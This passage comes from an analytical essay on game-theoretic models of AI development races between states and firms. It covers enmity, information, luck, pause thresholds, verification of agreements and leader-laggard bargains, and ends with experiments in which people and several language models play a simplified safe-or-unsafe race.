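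The comparisons between these figures are useful, but the figures are not forecasts, because the values of *μ* and *e* were chosen for convenience. Halving enmity lowers the danger in every column. Adding three teams raises it in every column, although with private information this can reverse when capability matters a lot. For example, at enmity 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the risk is 1.3 percent with five teams and 3 percent with two, because the winner among five teams is less likely to be weak.

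Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, and Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a case in which true information does harm. Whether private or public information is safer is less clear. At full enmity the two formulas give the same risk for any *μ* up to 1, which is why the table has ties. At *μ* = 2, the risk for two teams at full enmity is 0.33 with private information and 0.42 with public information. The risks differ because private information is dangerous only when every team is weak, which becomes rare as *μ* grows, while public information is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, which stays fairly common.

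At enmity 0.5 and *μ* = 1, the order is reversed. With public information, a leader takes every precaution when it is at least 0.5 ahead, which happens a quarter of the time. With private information, even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of only two thirds, because it does not know how far ahead it is.

The private-information formula is unreliable at very low enmity. For two teams with *μ* = 1, it gives a one-in-three chance of disaster at zero enmity, even though teams that don't mind who wins have no reason to cut safety. At that limit, the formula sets each team's safety equal to its capability, so every team scores exactly zero and an arbitrarily small change in safety would decide the race.

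Armstrong and colleagues propose lowering enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They write, "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." This sounds like Harari's view, except that in their model friendliness makes AI safer only by removing the reason to hurry.

Sharing the prize reduces the risk in the same way as friendlier relations. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to give a fraction *τ* of the winnings to good causes. If firms value those causes as highly as their own profits, a pledge of half the prize cuts an enmity of 1 to 0.5. With two teams and public information, the risk then falls from 0.67 to 0.42. If firms value the causes only 60 percent as highly as their own profits, enmity falls to 0.625 and the risk to 0.49. Bova and colleagues acknowledge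 that a winner may be powerful enough to ignore its pledge. Distrust therefore remains a problem, and probably a worse one for states, because no court has authority over them.

### When the leader can lose by bad luck

In the 2013 model, the team with the top score always wins, however small its lead. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, compares this rule to a cliff. When two teams are level, the slightest cut in safety turns a loss into a certain win, so each keeps cutting safety further than the other. Real research involves luck, so a team slightly behind may still win.

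Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put luck into the model. Two states compete for a powerful military technology, with scores and payoffs as before. If one state's score is higher by *d*, it wins with probability

1/[1 + exp(−*md*)].

Economists call this a contest function. The number *m* is the race's decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead determines the result. At *m* = 0, both sides are equally likely to win. A lead of 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time at *m* = 5 and 88 percent at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model reduces to the 2013 model.

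A dead heat shows how much this changes. Suppose two states know that they are exactly equal. In the 2013 model they take no precautions at all, because Δ is zero. With luck, a cut of *ε* in safety raises a state's chance of winning by only *mε*/4. Winning is still worth *es* more than losing, and the cut costs *ε*/2, since each state wins half the time. The two sides balance when

*s* = 2/(*me*).

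At an enmity of 0.9, the states choose a safety level of 0.22 if *m* is 10 and 0.44 if *m* is 5. Once *m* is below about 2.2, they take every precaution, even though they are evenly matched, hostile and fully informed. They do so because a state gains little from being reckless when the outcome depends largely on luck.

Luck also reverses the result about information. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that knowing a rival's capability usually lowers the danger, and raises it only when small leads decide the race. In their main simulation (*μ* = 1.44, enmity 0.9), public information is safer until *m* reaches about 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time. The 2013 formulas give nearly the same risk, about 0.49, for private and public information at those values of *μ* and enmity, so luck accounts for the difference.

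Openness reduces competition between states that turn out to be far apart, because the weaker one sees that cutting corners on safety will not be enough to win, but it increases competition between states that turn out to be level. Luck weakens the second effect most, because a small cut in safety helps a state most in a close race, and luck removes most of that advantage. A state that knows only its own weakness still takes risks against a rival it imagines to be ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the American missile build-up of the 1950s, among other cases. Adding luck to the model also removes the odd result at zero enmity, since safety under private information now rises to 1 as enmity disappears.

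This matters for plans such as the AI Futures Project's, in which the two governments open their research to each other. If the race is not very decisive, inspections could reduce the danger even before the governments agree on what to do with the results. But in a decisive race, learning that they are evenly matched could make both countries less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be indecisive early on and decisive near the end, so openness without an agreement might become harmful when superintelligence is close.

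In a 2022 summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that top AI companies regularly published their results and still spent heavily on safety, which the 2013 model would not predict. This behavior fits an indecisive race, but it also fits companies that thought the finish was a long way off. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying heavily on any single model, including their own.

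In the basic model the loser's carelessness harms nobody, but a country that is losing an AI race will presumably be running powerful systems of its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore extend the model so that the loser's safety also affects the risk. They find that both states then take less care, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions while part of the benefit goes to its rival's project. For two teams at full enmity with *μ* = 1, no information and no luck, giving the winner's and loser's safety equal weight lowers each team's safety from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the risk from 0.50 to 0.75.

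### Careful and reckless rivals

In the models so far, all the competitors care equally about avoiding a disaster. People who argue for racing usually assume that they don't, and that a careful state needs to beat a reckless one. The LessWrong post includes a small model of this situation, with algebra that a commenter corrected.

Suppose a careful developer cares only whether the winning AI is safe. Its own AI would be safe with a probability of 90 percent and its rival's with a probability of 30 percent, but it has only a 10 percent chance of winning. It could raise that to 50 percent by copying its rival's recklessness, but its AI would then be no safer than its rival's. Assume a straight-line trade-off between these extremes. The chance of a safe outcome is 36 percent if the developer changes nothing, and it peaks at about 39 percent if the developer gives up enough safety to raise its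 chance of winning to 25 percent. A developer that already has a better than 25 percent chance of winning should not give up any safety.

So a careful developer can have a good reason to hurry, even without enmity. But the gain is three percentage points, the advice applies only to a developer that is far behind, and the calculation holds the rival's behaviour fixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues let both states adjust their behaviour. They assume that autocracies care less about a disaster than democracies do, by analogy with evidence that democracies take more care to limit military casualties. A democracy then chooses less safety against an autocracy than it would against another democracy, so it loses some of the carefulness that was the reason for wanting it to win.

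A long lead may not ensure safety either. In the 2013 model with public information, a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution and the laggard (the state that is behind) gives up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studied when states deploy a technology before they have learned to limit its risks. It found that a laggard sometimes does this in the hope of getting ahead, if the rivals are very hostile and it is fairly close in capability. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. If the laggard is weak, or the rivals are only moderately hostile, it leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up.

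The 2013 payoffs show why enmity matters so much. Suppose the leader is about to succeed safely, and the laggard could finish first by deploying an untested system with a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. At enmity 0.5, waiting is worth 0.5 to the laggard and deploying is worth 0.3, so it waits. At enmity 0.9, waiting is worth only 0.1 and deploying is still worth 0.3, so it deploys the untested system.

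This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead to make AI safer. China is capable and would probably see an American victory as a disaster, and a laggard gambles under those conditions. A bigger lead would help only if it left China too weak to gamble.

### Safer methods, bolder use

Better safety research seems to avoid these problems, since a state can do it alone and give the results away. In the 2013 model it always helps, because halving the amount that safety precautions slow a state down has the same effect as doubling *μ*, and a higher *μ* never raises the risk.

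Later models allow for risk compensation, in which people take more risk because an activity has become safer. Suppose a company can release a modest system with a 5 percent chance of disaster or a bold one with a 20 percent chance, and it chooses the modest one because it judges the other too dangerous. A breakthrough then cuts these risks to 3 and 5 percent. The company now releases the bold system, and the public faces the same 5 percent chance of disaster as before. Competition makes the bold system more tempting, because a rival with the same breakthrough can release one too. Stafford and colleagues find that when states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or even reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer.

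The research group Modeling Cooperation built an interactive version of a related model by Trager and four co-authors. The group's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that safety gains survive when companies already push performance as far as they practically can, because those companies cannot respond to the extra safety by taking more risks. Large gains also survive, because they eventually bring companies to that limit. Small gains made by fairly careful companies are most at risk. A safety breakthrough could leave the world in more danger than before only under restrictive assumptions, which Modeling Cooperation considers "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

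This weakens Rendall and colleagues' case for giving alignment methods away but does not defeat it. Competitors might use some of the added safety to move faster, but the extra speed would rarely add more risk than the methods remove.

### What the models take for granted

All these models assume that making AI safer slows a competitor down. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, call this a "safety tax" and have each competitor divide its spending between safety and performance. The assumption is so common that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the trade-off between safety and computing power as a familiar mechanism. But it is only partly true, because an AI that ignores its instructions works poorly as a product or a weapon, so some work on control should make a competitor stronger. If all safety work did this, every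 team would choose full safety and the race would be harmless.

The 2013 model also assumes that each tenth of safety, from the first to the last, slows a developer by the same amount. Real developers can probably catch obvious faults quickly but need far longer to find subtle ones. If so, developers in a fierce race would still take the quick precautions but drop the slow ones, which may be the ones that matter most for superintelligence.

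The models also assume that a disaster would hurt everyone equally. In an ordinary technology race, a firm that comes second can profit from the pioneer's mistakes, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that waiting gives no such protection if the pioneer's mistake ruins everyone. This assumption fits a superintelligence nobody controls, but not an accident that mainly hurts the country that caused it. The risk of that kind of accident would make each side more careful out of self-interest. The models also count an AI that works perfectly as a success, even if it helps its owners seize power. They leave out war as well, so a losing team can cut its safety precautions but cannot bomb the winner's data centres.

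Finally, the competitors cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues remark that coordination might let teams escape a dangerous equilibrium, but their model includes no way to coordinate. Researchers can therefore use these models to calculate how dangerous an unregulated race would be, but not to test whether an agreement would hold. The teams also cannot stop, though later models allow it. Roussel and colleagues add the option of a moratorium, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) two firms choose their speed at every moment and may set it to zero.

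## Models in which holding back serves each state's own interest

A disaster with advanced AI would hurt the state that caused it, so a state might hold back without caring about anyone else. In models where states can stop racing, we can see when self-interest would lead them to stop and whether they would have to trust each other first. The results depend mainly on how dangerous each state believes the technology to be and how soon it would notice if its rival started racing again.

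### How dangerous AI has to seem

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose once, either to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that pauses stops for long enough to remove all risk of disaster and then carries on. It may still win, though less often if its rival races. Each state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, and −*C* if the winner loses control of its AI. *W*, the winner's advantage, works like enmity and runs from 0 to 1. *C*, the harm from a disaster, has no upper limit, so a disaster can be far worse than defeat. In the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with full enmity was indifferent between disaster and defeat.

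Roussel and colleagues put the risk from racing at 15 percent, drawing on surveys of AI researchers. Two equal states that make the same choice each win half the time. If only one of them races, it wins 82 percent of the time at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty in their charts.

Write *q* for the risk of disaster if a racing state wins, *ℓ* for a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and *B* for the boost from racing, which is 1.5 here. A state does better to pause when its rival pauses if

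*C* ≥ (*W*/*q*) × [1 − exp(−*B*)] × *ℓ* − 1,

and does better to pause even when its rival races if

*C* ≥ [(1 − *q*)*W*/*q*] × [exp(*B*) − 1] × *ℓ* − 1.

For two equal states with *W* = 1, both race if the harm from a disaster is below 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does if the harm is above 8.9. Between these thresholds, pausing is best for each state only if its rival pauses too, so the states are in a trust dilemma. The thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9 if *W* is 0.7, and to 0.8 and 2.2 if *W* stays at 1 but technological uncertainty doubles.

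We can also vary how risky the two governments believe racing is, while holding fixed the harm from a disaster and the boost from racing. Suppose a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a disaster −1. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5, because the state wins half the time at no risk, while racing wins 82 percent of the time. At a believed risk of 10 percent, each win by racing is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, so racing is worth 0.65 and the state should race. At 30 percent, each win is worth only 0.4, so racing is worth 0.33 and the state should pause.

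| Believed risk of disaster | If the rival pauses: pause / race | If the rival races: pause / race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 / 0.65 | 0.10 / 0.35 | Race |
| 20% | 0.50 / 0.49 | 0.02 / 0.20 | Pause if 95% sure the rival will |
| 30% | 0.50 / 0.33 | −0.06 / 0.05 | Pause if 39% sure |
| 40% | 0.50 / 0.16 | −0.14 / −0.10 | Pause if 12% sure |
| 50% | 0.50 / 0.00 | −0.23 / −0.25 | Pause |

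If a state believes the risk is above 19 percent, its best reply to a rival that pauses is to pause too. Above 47 percent, pausing is best even if the rival races. Between those two figures, pausing is best only if the state is confident enough that its rival will pause. The last column gives the minimum confidence needed, using the formula for *p* in the first section. This minimum falls quickly as the believed risk rises, so fear of the technology can make up for a lack of trust in the rival.

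These percentages depend heavily on how bad a disaster would be. If a disaster counts as −9 instead of −1, the two flips come at 4 and 15 percent. If it is no worse than defeat, they come at 39 and 64 percent. Two governments that agree about the risk could therefore still disagree about whether to pause.

Most of the result depends on the assumption that pausing removes all the risk. If a paused project still carried a 10 percent risk of disaster, the first flip in the worked example would come at 27 percent instead of 19. The result also depends on both governments holding the right beliefs. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and new safety institutes as signs that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, but most of this evidence is American or British and is a weak indication of what Chinese leaders think. They concede that the room for a moratorium "currently appears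 limited".

The two states' incentives differ when one has a lead. Suppose that one state would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice, with *W* = 1 and *q* back at 15 percent. If the loss from disaster exceeds 1.4, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard follows only if the loss exceeds 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above 3.6 both pause, and neither needs to trust the other's goodwill. The laggard only has to see that pausing is in the leader's own interest.

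In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh find a similar pattern in a model where the players can change course at any time. Two firms each choose how fast to advance, at a speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

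The firms can keep pace with safety, and so run no risk, if the hazard from racing is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Endless racing stops being an equilibrium once the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. The second cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone loses growth while its rival keeps reducing its profits, whereas if both slow down, each avoids some of the harm from the other.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a constant hazard, the cutoffs are a 39 percent and a 63 percent chance of disaster per period of racing. These are enormous risks, but a period is long enough for two racing firms to multiply their profits by 2.7, and the firms lose only future profits in a disaster. A government that cared about its citizens' lives would slow down at lower risks. With faster safety research, the cutoffs also fall. If *g* is 0.9, they are 10 and 18 percent, because firms then give up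 little growth by keeping pace with safety.

The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three zones, with boundaries at 51.5 and 92.1 percent risk of disaster. The boundaries vary widely from model to model, so a government cannot use any of them to decide at what level of risk it should stop.

### Why shared ruin may deter nobody

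In the models above, more danger leads to more restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a race in which it does not. Two identical states choose when to deploy an AI worth *V*. Deployment costs *I*. The AI is safe with probability *π*, which rises the longer the states wait, because safety research continues. If the AI is unsafe, both states lose *D*. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

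- Deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Coming second: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a state compares them. The state deploys if *V* exceeds *I*/*π*. But deploying is better than nobody deploying only if *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*. The range between those two values is the "suicide region", in which each state deploys even though it expects to do worse than if nobody deployed.

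For example, let *V* be 100, *I* 10, *π* 0.8 and *D* 400. Deploying first is worth −10 and coming second is worth −80, so both states rush. Deploying first would be worth 40 if a state waited until *π* reached 0.9, but it can do so only if its rival waits too. Doubling *D* makes deploying first worth −90 and coming second −160, but the difference is still 70, so both states still rush.

This conclusion depends on assuming that the rival will deploy immediately if you do not. Suppose instead that each state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, and that both get 0 if neither deploys. Waiting is then worth −80(1 − *p*), which beats −10 once *p* exceeds 87.5 percent. If *D* is 800, *p* need only exceed 44 percent. So a worse disaster does encourage restraint once a state thinks its rival might wait. The original model cannot show this because it starts from a race that both states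 expect to continue.

In this model, danger could also make a race worse. Suppose that a state thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Coming second is now worth −120, so the advantage of going first grows from 70 to 110. If *D* is 800, the advantage grows to 150. Alarming news about AI could make a state hurry if it considers itself more careful than its rival. This is a serious problem for the argument that the more careful side should build first, because both sides can believe that they are the more careful one.

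Guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize would reduce the rush. In the example with *D* at 400, a share of 47 percent would keep a state from deploying until the two states' combined expected benefits outweighed the expected harm. Inspections would help while the rival was clearly years from success, but near the end they could tempt the losing state to gamble on an untested system. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* therefore recommends combining verification with prize-sharing.

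### What verification must achieve

A state that would cheat if nobody was watching may still comply if its rival can see it and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm keeps to the speed of safety as long as the other does, and if either departs from it, both race forever. When the hazard is too low to rule out racing by itself, this threat sustains restraint if and only if each firm does at least as well when both hold back as when both race. The firms don't need to like or trust each other, but each must be able to see what the other is building.

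AI companies often use models internally before they release them, which gives a firm that cheats time to build a lead in secret. At the values of *α*, *β* and *g* used above and the discount rate in the paper's illustrations, firms facing a hazard of 0.75 per period (a 53 percent chance of disaster) can sustain restraint only if they learn of rivals' new models within 0.27 of a period. At a hazard of 0.9, the delay can be as long as 0.61 of a period. Above the upper cutoff for the hazard, the delay no longer matters, because a firm prefers to slow down even if its rival races.

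Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race in which a firm that stops cannot start again. Stopping alone can make sense if the rival will see it and then stop too. If monitoring is very noisy, the news arrives too late, and both firms may race until disaster strikes. The outcome also depends on trust, which here means each firm's confidence that the other is rational and does not require goodwill. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is intermediate, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

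*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out how good inspections would have to be when a leader and a follower may agree to pause but either could cheat. Each gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both race.

If inspectors catch a cheating state in time, the other state starts racing again and the cheater gets 1. Let *d* be the probability of this. Cheating is then worth 3.2(1 − *d*) + *d*, which is no more than 2.5 once *d* reaches 32 percent. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they miss two out of three secret programmes. This supports Katzke and Futerman's hope that imperfect verification could be enough, even in a prisoner's dilemma, where they were more pessimistic.

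However, a state that cheated despite the deterrent, because it miscalculated or valued victory more than its rival supposed, would still succeed 68 percent of the time. If the leader wanted to cut that to 10 percent at the start of the pause, the monitoring would cost each state about 5.2 at Gan's assumed prices, but each gains only 1.5 from the agreement. A government that will not rely on its rival's incentives may therefore find that the inspections it wants cost more than the agreement is worth.

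The threat to restart must also be credible. In the example, a state that catches its rival cheating gets 1 by racing and 0.6 by waiting, so it races. But if a race looks deadly enough, the state would rather let its rival get ahead. Gan tries a scenario in which an immediate race would end in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, and finds that no amount of monitoring can deter cheating at first. Fear of a race makes the two states want an agreement but less willing to enforce it. The threat becomes credible after about six months of pause, once safety research has made a race less dangerous.

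### How computing growth erodes a pause

Catching a cheat helps only if there is still time to respond. In Gan's main example, the follower begins six months behind but would need 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped, which leaves 12 months to respond. The follower would slow down as it catches up because it learns much of what it knows from the leader and would have less left to learn.

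The window shrinks even if both states comply fully. Companies keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme launched two years into the pause would start from the same level of capability as one launched on the first day, but it would have far more chips.

Gan measures monitoring by the average number of times a month it would expose a secret programme. The shorter the window, the higher this rate must be to keep the chance of catching a cheat at 32 percent. A state gains 1.5 from the agreement, and a monitoring rate of 1 would cost it 27, so it will accept a rate of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

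| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring rate needed | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the window falls below 6.9 months. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, calls for a five-year pause.

This date depends heavily on other assumptions. If monitoring cost half as much, the states could keep the agreement going until month 31.8, but if it cost twice as much, they would never start. The limit would fall to month 10.9 if a state needed two months to restart its own programme after catching a cheat, or if computing power doubled every three months. Requiring both states to do the same amount of safety research would extend the limit to month 25.5, because compliance would be safer and cheating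 less tempting by comparison.

Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. That is too short for any agreement at the original monitoring cost, but long enough at half that cost. If the states are also equal in capability, a secret programme puts the cheat ahead at once. An agreement could still last until month 12.4 if a cheat needed a 12-month lead to dominate, but it could never start if six months were enough. This confirms part of Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties, that they fail when a short lead is decisive.

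These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and assumed that inspectors never raise false alarms. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than its exact length, because it follows from letting computing power grow while capability stands still. Gan takes that growth as given, but negotiators could limit it. Freezing the stock of chips would stop growth in computing power from shortening the window, although better algorithms could still do so.

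### A bargain between leader and laggard

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider a deal in which only the laggard gives up research. In return, the leader shares one of its older discoveries each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, the other resumes the race for good. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they do not build weapons.

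In each period of the model, the two states decide whether to do research, and the leader decides how much to share. Research brings useful discoveries but sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. One discovery, nobody knows which, will produce a transformative AI that benefits its owner and harms the other state in every later period. If the laggard stops its research, it gives up its chance of winning but gets free technology from the leader and suffers fewer accidents. The leader loses some of its commercial advantage by sharing, but it no longer has a competitor.

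Each side's willingness to make the deal depends on the gap between them, which Stafford and Trager measure in discoveries. In their main example, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, the laggard thinks it has a good enough chance of winning to keep racing. If it is three or more behind, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. With other values in the model, the deal can work for a wider range of gaps. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up with or without a deal.

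Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. In the main example, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 per period. When Stafford and Trager reduce that loss to 1, the laggard would accept a deal whatever the gap between the two states, but the leader no longer fears defeat enough to offer one.

Sharing technology can also work where payments would fail. If the leader paid the laggard to do no research, the leader's advantage would keep growing until it could safely stop paying. The laggard would expect this and refuse the deal. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its promise. The same reasoning counts against Aschenbrenner's plan to wait for a clear American victory before offering China a deal.

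The deal can hold even if one side cannot inspect the other. The laggard may gain nothing from secret research if transformative AI is many discoveries away, or if accidents are common or severe. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share on a fixed schedule instead, though a run of bad luck in its research may leave it with nothing new to share, which would end the deal.

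The bargain makes the world safer only by closing one of two risky projects, while the leader's continues. In the model, transformative AI itself carries no risk of loss of control, so a deal like this would do little good if the main danger came from the leader's final system. The bargain also requires the laggard to accept defeat. A state that expected conquest or tyranny to follow might refuse, however far behind it was.

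### Where trust is needed and where checking is enough

States need neither trust nor inspections if both believe that racing is dangerous enough to avoid even when the other side races. In the worked example, both must believe the risk is above 47 percent, or above 15 percent if disaster is nine times as bad. If only one government believes this, that government pauses alone, and its rival wins 82 percent of the time with all the risks of racing. So the states would need to agree about the danger. Even hostile rivals could reach that agreement by studying the technology separately, because the same evidence could convince both.

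When fear is more moderate, checking can replace trust. Gan's two states would both cheat if nobody was watching, but a one-in-three chance of detection deters them for a while. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also hold back if they learn about each other's models quickly enough. Neither model assumes any goodwill, so these results contradict the claim that trust must come first, as a general rule. They fit better with the claim that agreement must come first, although informal mutual restraint could replace a treaty.

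Trust becomes necessary when states prefer mutual restraint but cannot observe each other's actions clearly or early enough. In the worked example, a government that puts the risk at 20 percent and has no inspectors must be 95 percent sure that its rival will hold back. This is trust only in Kydd's narrow sense, and none of the models requires the fuller kind that Hollis and Wheeler describe.

If states believe the danger is too low, neither trust nor checking will stop them from racing. In the worked example, a state that puts the risk at 10 percent races even if it is certain that its rival will pause, so an agreement would also need penalties or a way to share the prize.

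Good inspections do not guarantee restraint either. In Gan's model, and at intermediate hazards in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, mutual racing remains stable even when mutual restraint is possible. Two states that expect a race can therefore keep racing even though both would prefer to stop and each could verify that the other had stopped.

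## Race experiments with people and language models, and expert surveys

Experiments can show how people play a game when theory doesn't settle the outcome. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a simplified AI race for money. Of the 471 people they recruited online between June 2024 and July 2025, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time, and some failed a test of the rules.

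### How people played the race

Each player ran an imaginary technology company and raced against one other company. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in each round, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company that had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

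Only a winner could then suffer a setback, which would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the player's group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in a third of its rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything.

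The rules imply the following average earnings, in points, for companies that make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | If the rival is always Safe: Safe / Unsafe | If the rival is always Unsafe: Safe / Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 / 109 | 5 / 61 |
| 60% | 59 / 49 | 5 / 27 |
| 90% | 59 / 12 | 5 / 7 |

At 10 percent, Unsafe has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, the companies are in a trust dilemma. A company should play Safe at 60 percent if it is at least 68 percent sure that its rival will, according to the formula for *p* in the first section. At 90 percent, it needs to be only 3 percent sure.

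If players had reasoned this way, nearly all would have played Safe when the maximum risk was 90 percent. But from the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference.

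The researchers added the 10 percent group later. Its players chose Unsafe more often, but 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounted for nationality, other personal traits, and the influence of paired players on each other.

People who chose Unsafe may still have taken the danger into account, because a company could mix its choices. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A single Unsafe round is enough to win outright, and even in the 90 percent group it carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback. This tactic earns 99 points on average, compared with 59 for never choosing Unsafe. The game therefore rewards even a very small lead, and each player has reason to fear that the other will try to get one.

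### What made players take risks

Players' choices depended more on what their opponents did than on the size of the risk. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the opponent had done so in the round before, though this estimate comes from an analysis Domingos and Han had not planned. In their planned analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless overall, the effect was about half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. Players' general appetite for risk, measured by their choice among six gambles before the race, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

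The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both companies had just chosen Safe, players who were further ahead took fewer risks, but this effect was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead seem to have been slightly more likely to choose it again.

The experiment's most serious limitation as a test of the precondition claim is that a setback hurt only the company that had taken the risk, whereas a disaster with advanced AI could hurt everyone. A company that played Safe and lost kept its earnings, however reckless the winner was. If the winner's failure ruined both companies, caution would no longer protect the loser. People might then take more risks because being careful gained them nothing, or fewer because they would be endangering someone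 else. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

The experiment also cannot show how much rivalry adds to the danger, because every player had a rival. Choosing Unsafe paid more in every round, so people playing alone might have chosen it often too. The experiment did not vary how much players minded losing to a particular opponent, so it did not test the theoretical prediction that enmity lowers safety.

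Players chose Unsafe more than half the time even though they could monitor each other. After each round, they saw their opponent's choice, progress and accumulated risk, which is better information than any inspector of AI projects is likely to have. However, they could not talk, make an agreement or punish a cheat except by taking risks themselves, so the experiment is weak evidence of what inspections could achieve as part of a treaty.

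### The same race with language models

Companies and governments may come to rely on AI systems for advice about races like this one, so how those systems play matters. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), including Domingos and Han, tested seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Most of the models were small and cheap, and each played the game against a copy of itself. The table compares people with the five models for which the study gives rates at each level of risk. The figures for people exclude the first round.

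| Player, from most to least Unsafe overall | Unsafe at 10% maximum risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Of Anthropic's two models, Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe in 22 percent of the first five rounds and Claude Opus 5 in 33 percent. Opus 5's average is misleading because the model chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when the risk was high.

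Pham and colleagues call this kind of behaviour an "extreme policy". A model tends to follow nearly the same course in every race, whereas people differ widely from one another. The researchers compared all the races with eleven common patterns of play. People's races appeared in every pattern, but 95 percent of GPT-5 nano's races fitted just three, all mostly Safe. The label does not suit GPT-5.4 nano, which played in a scattered way. More than half of its races fitted none of the patterns.

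GPT-5.4 nano also shows that averages can mislead, because it chose Unsafe about as often as people did but hardly responded to its opponent. The opponent's last move accounted for 48 percent of the information that helped a statistical model predict people's choices, but only 7 percent for GPT-5.4 nano's choices. Of the seven models, Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people on this measure, at 51 percent, though it took far fewer risks.

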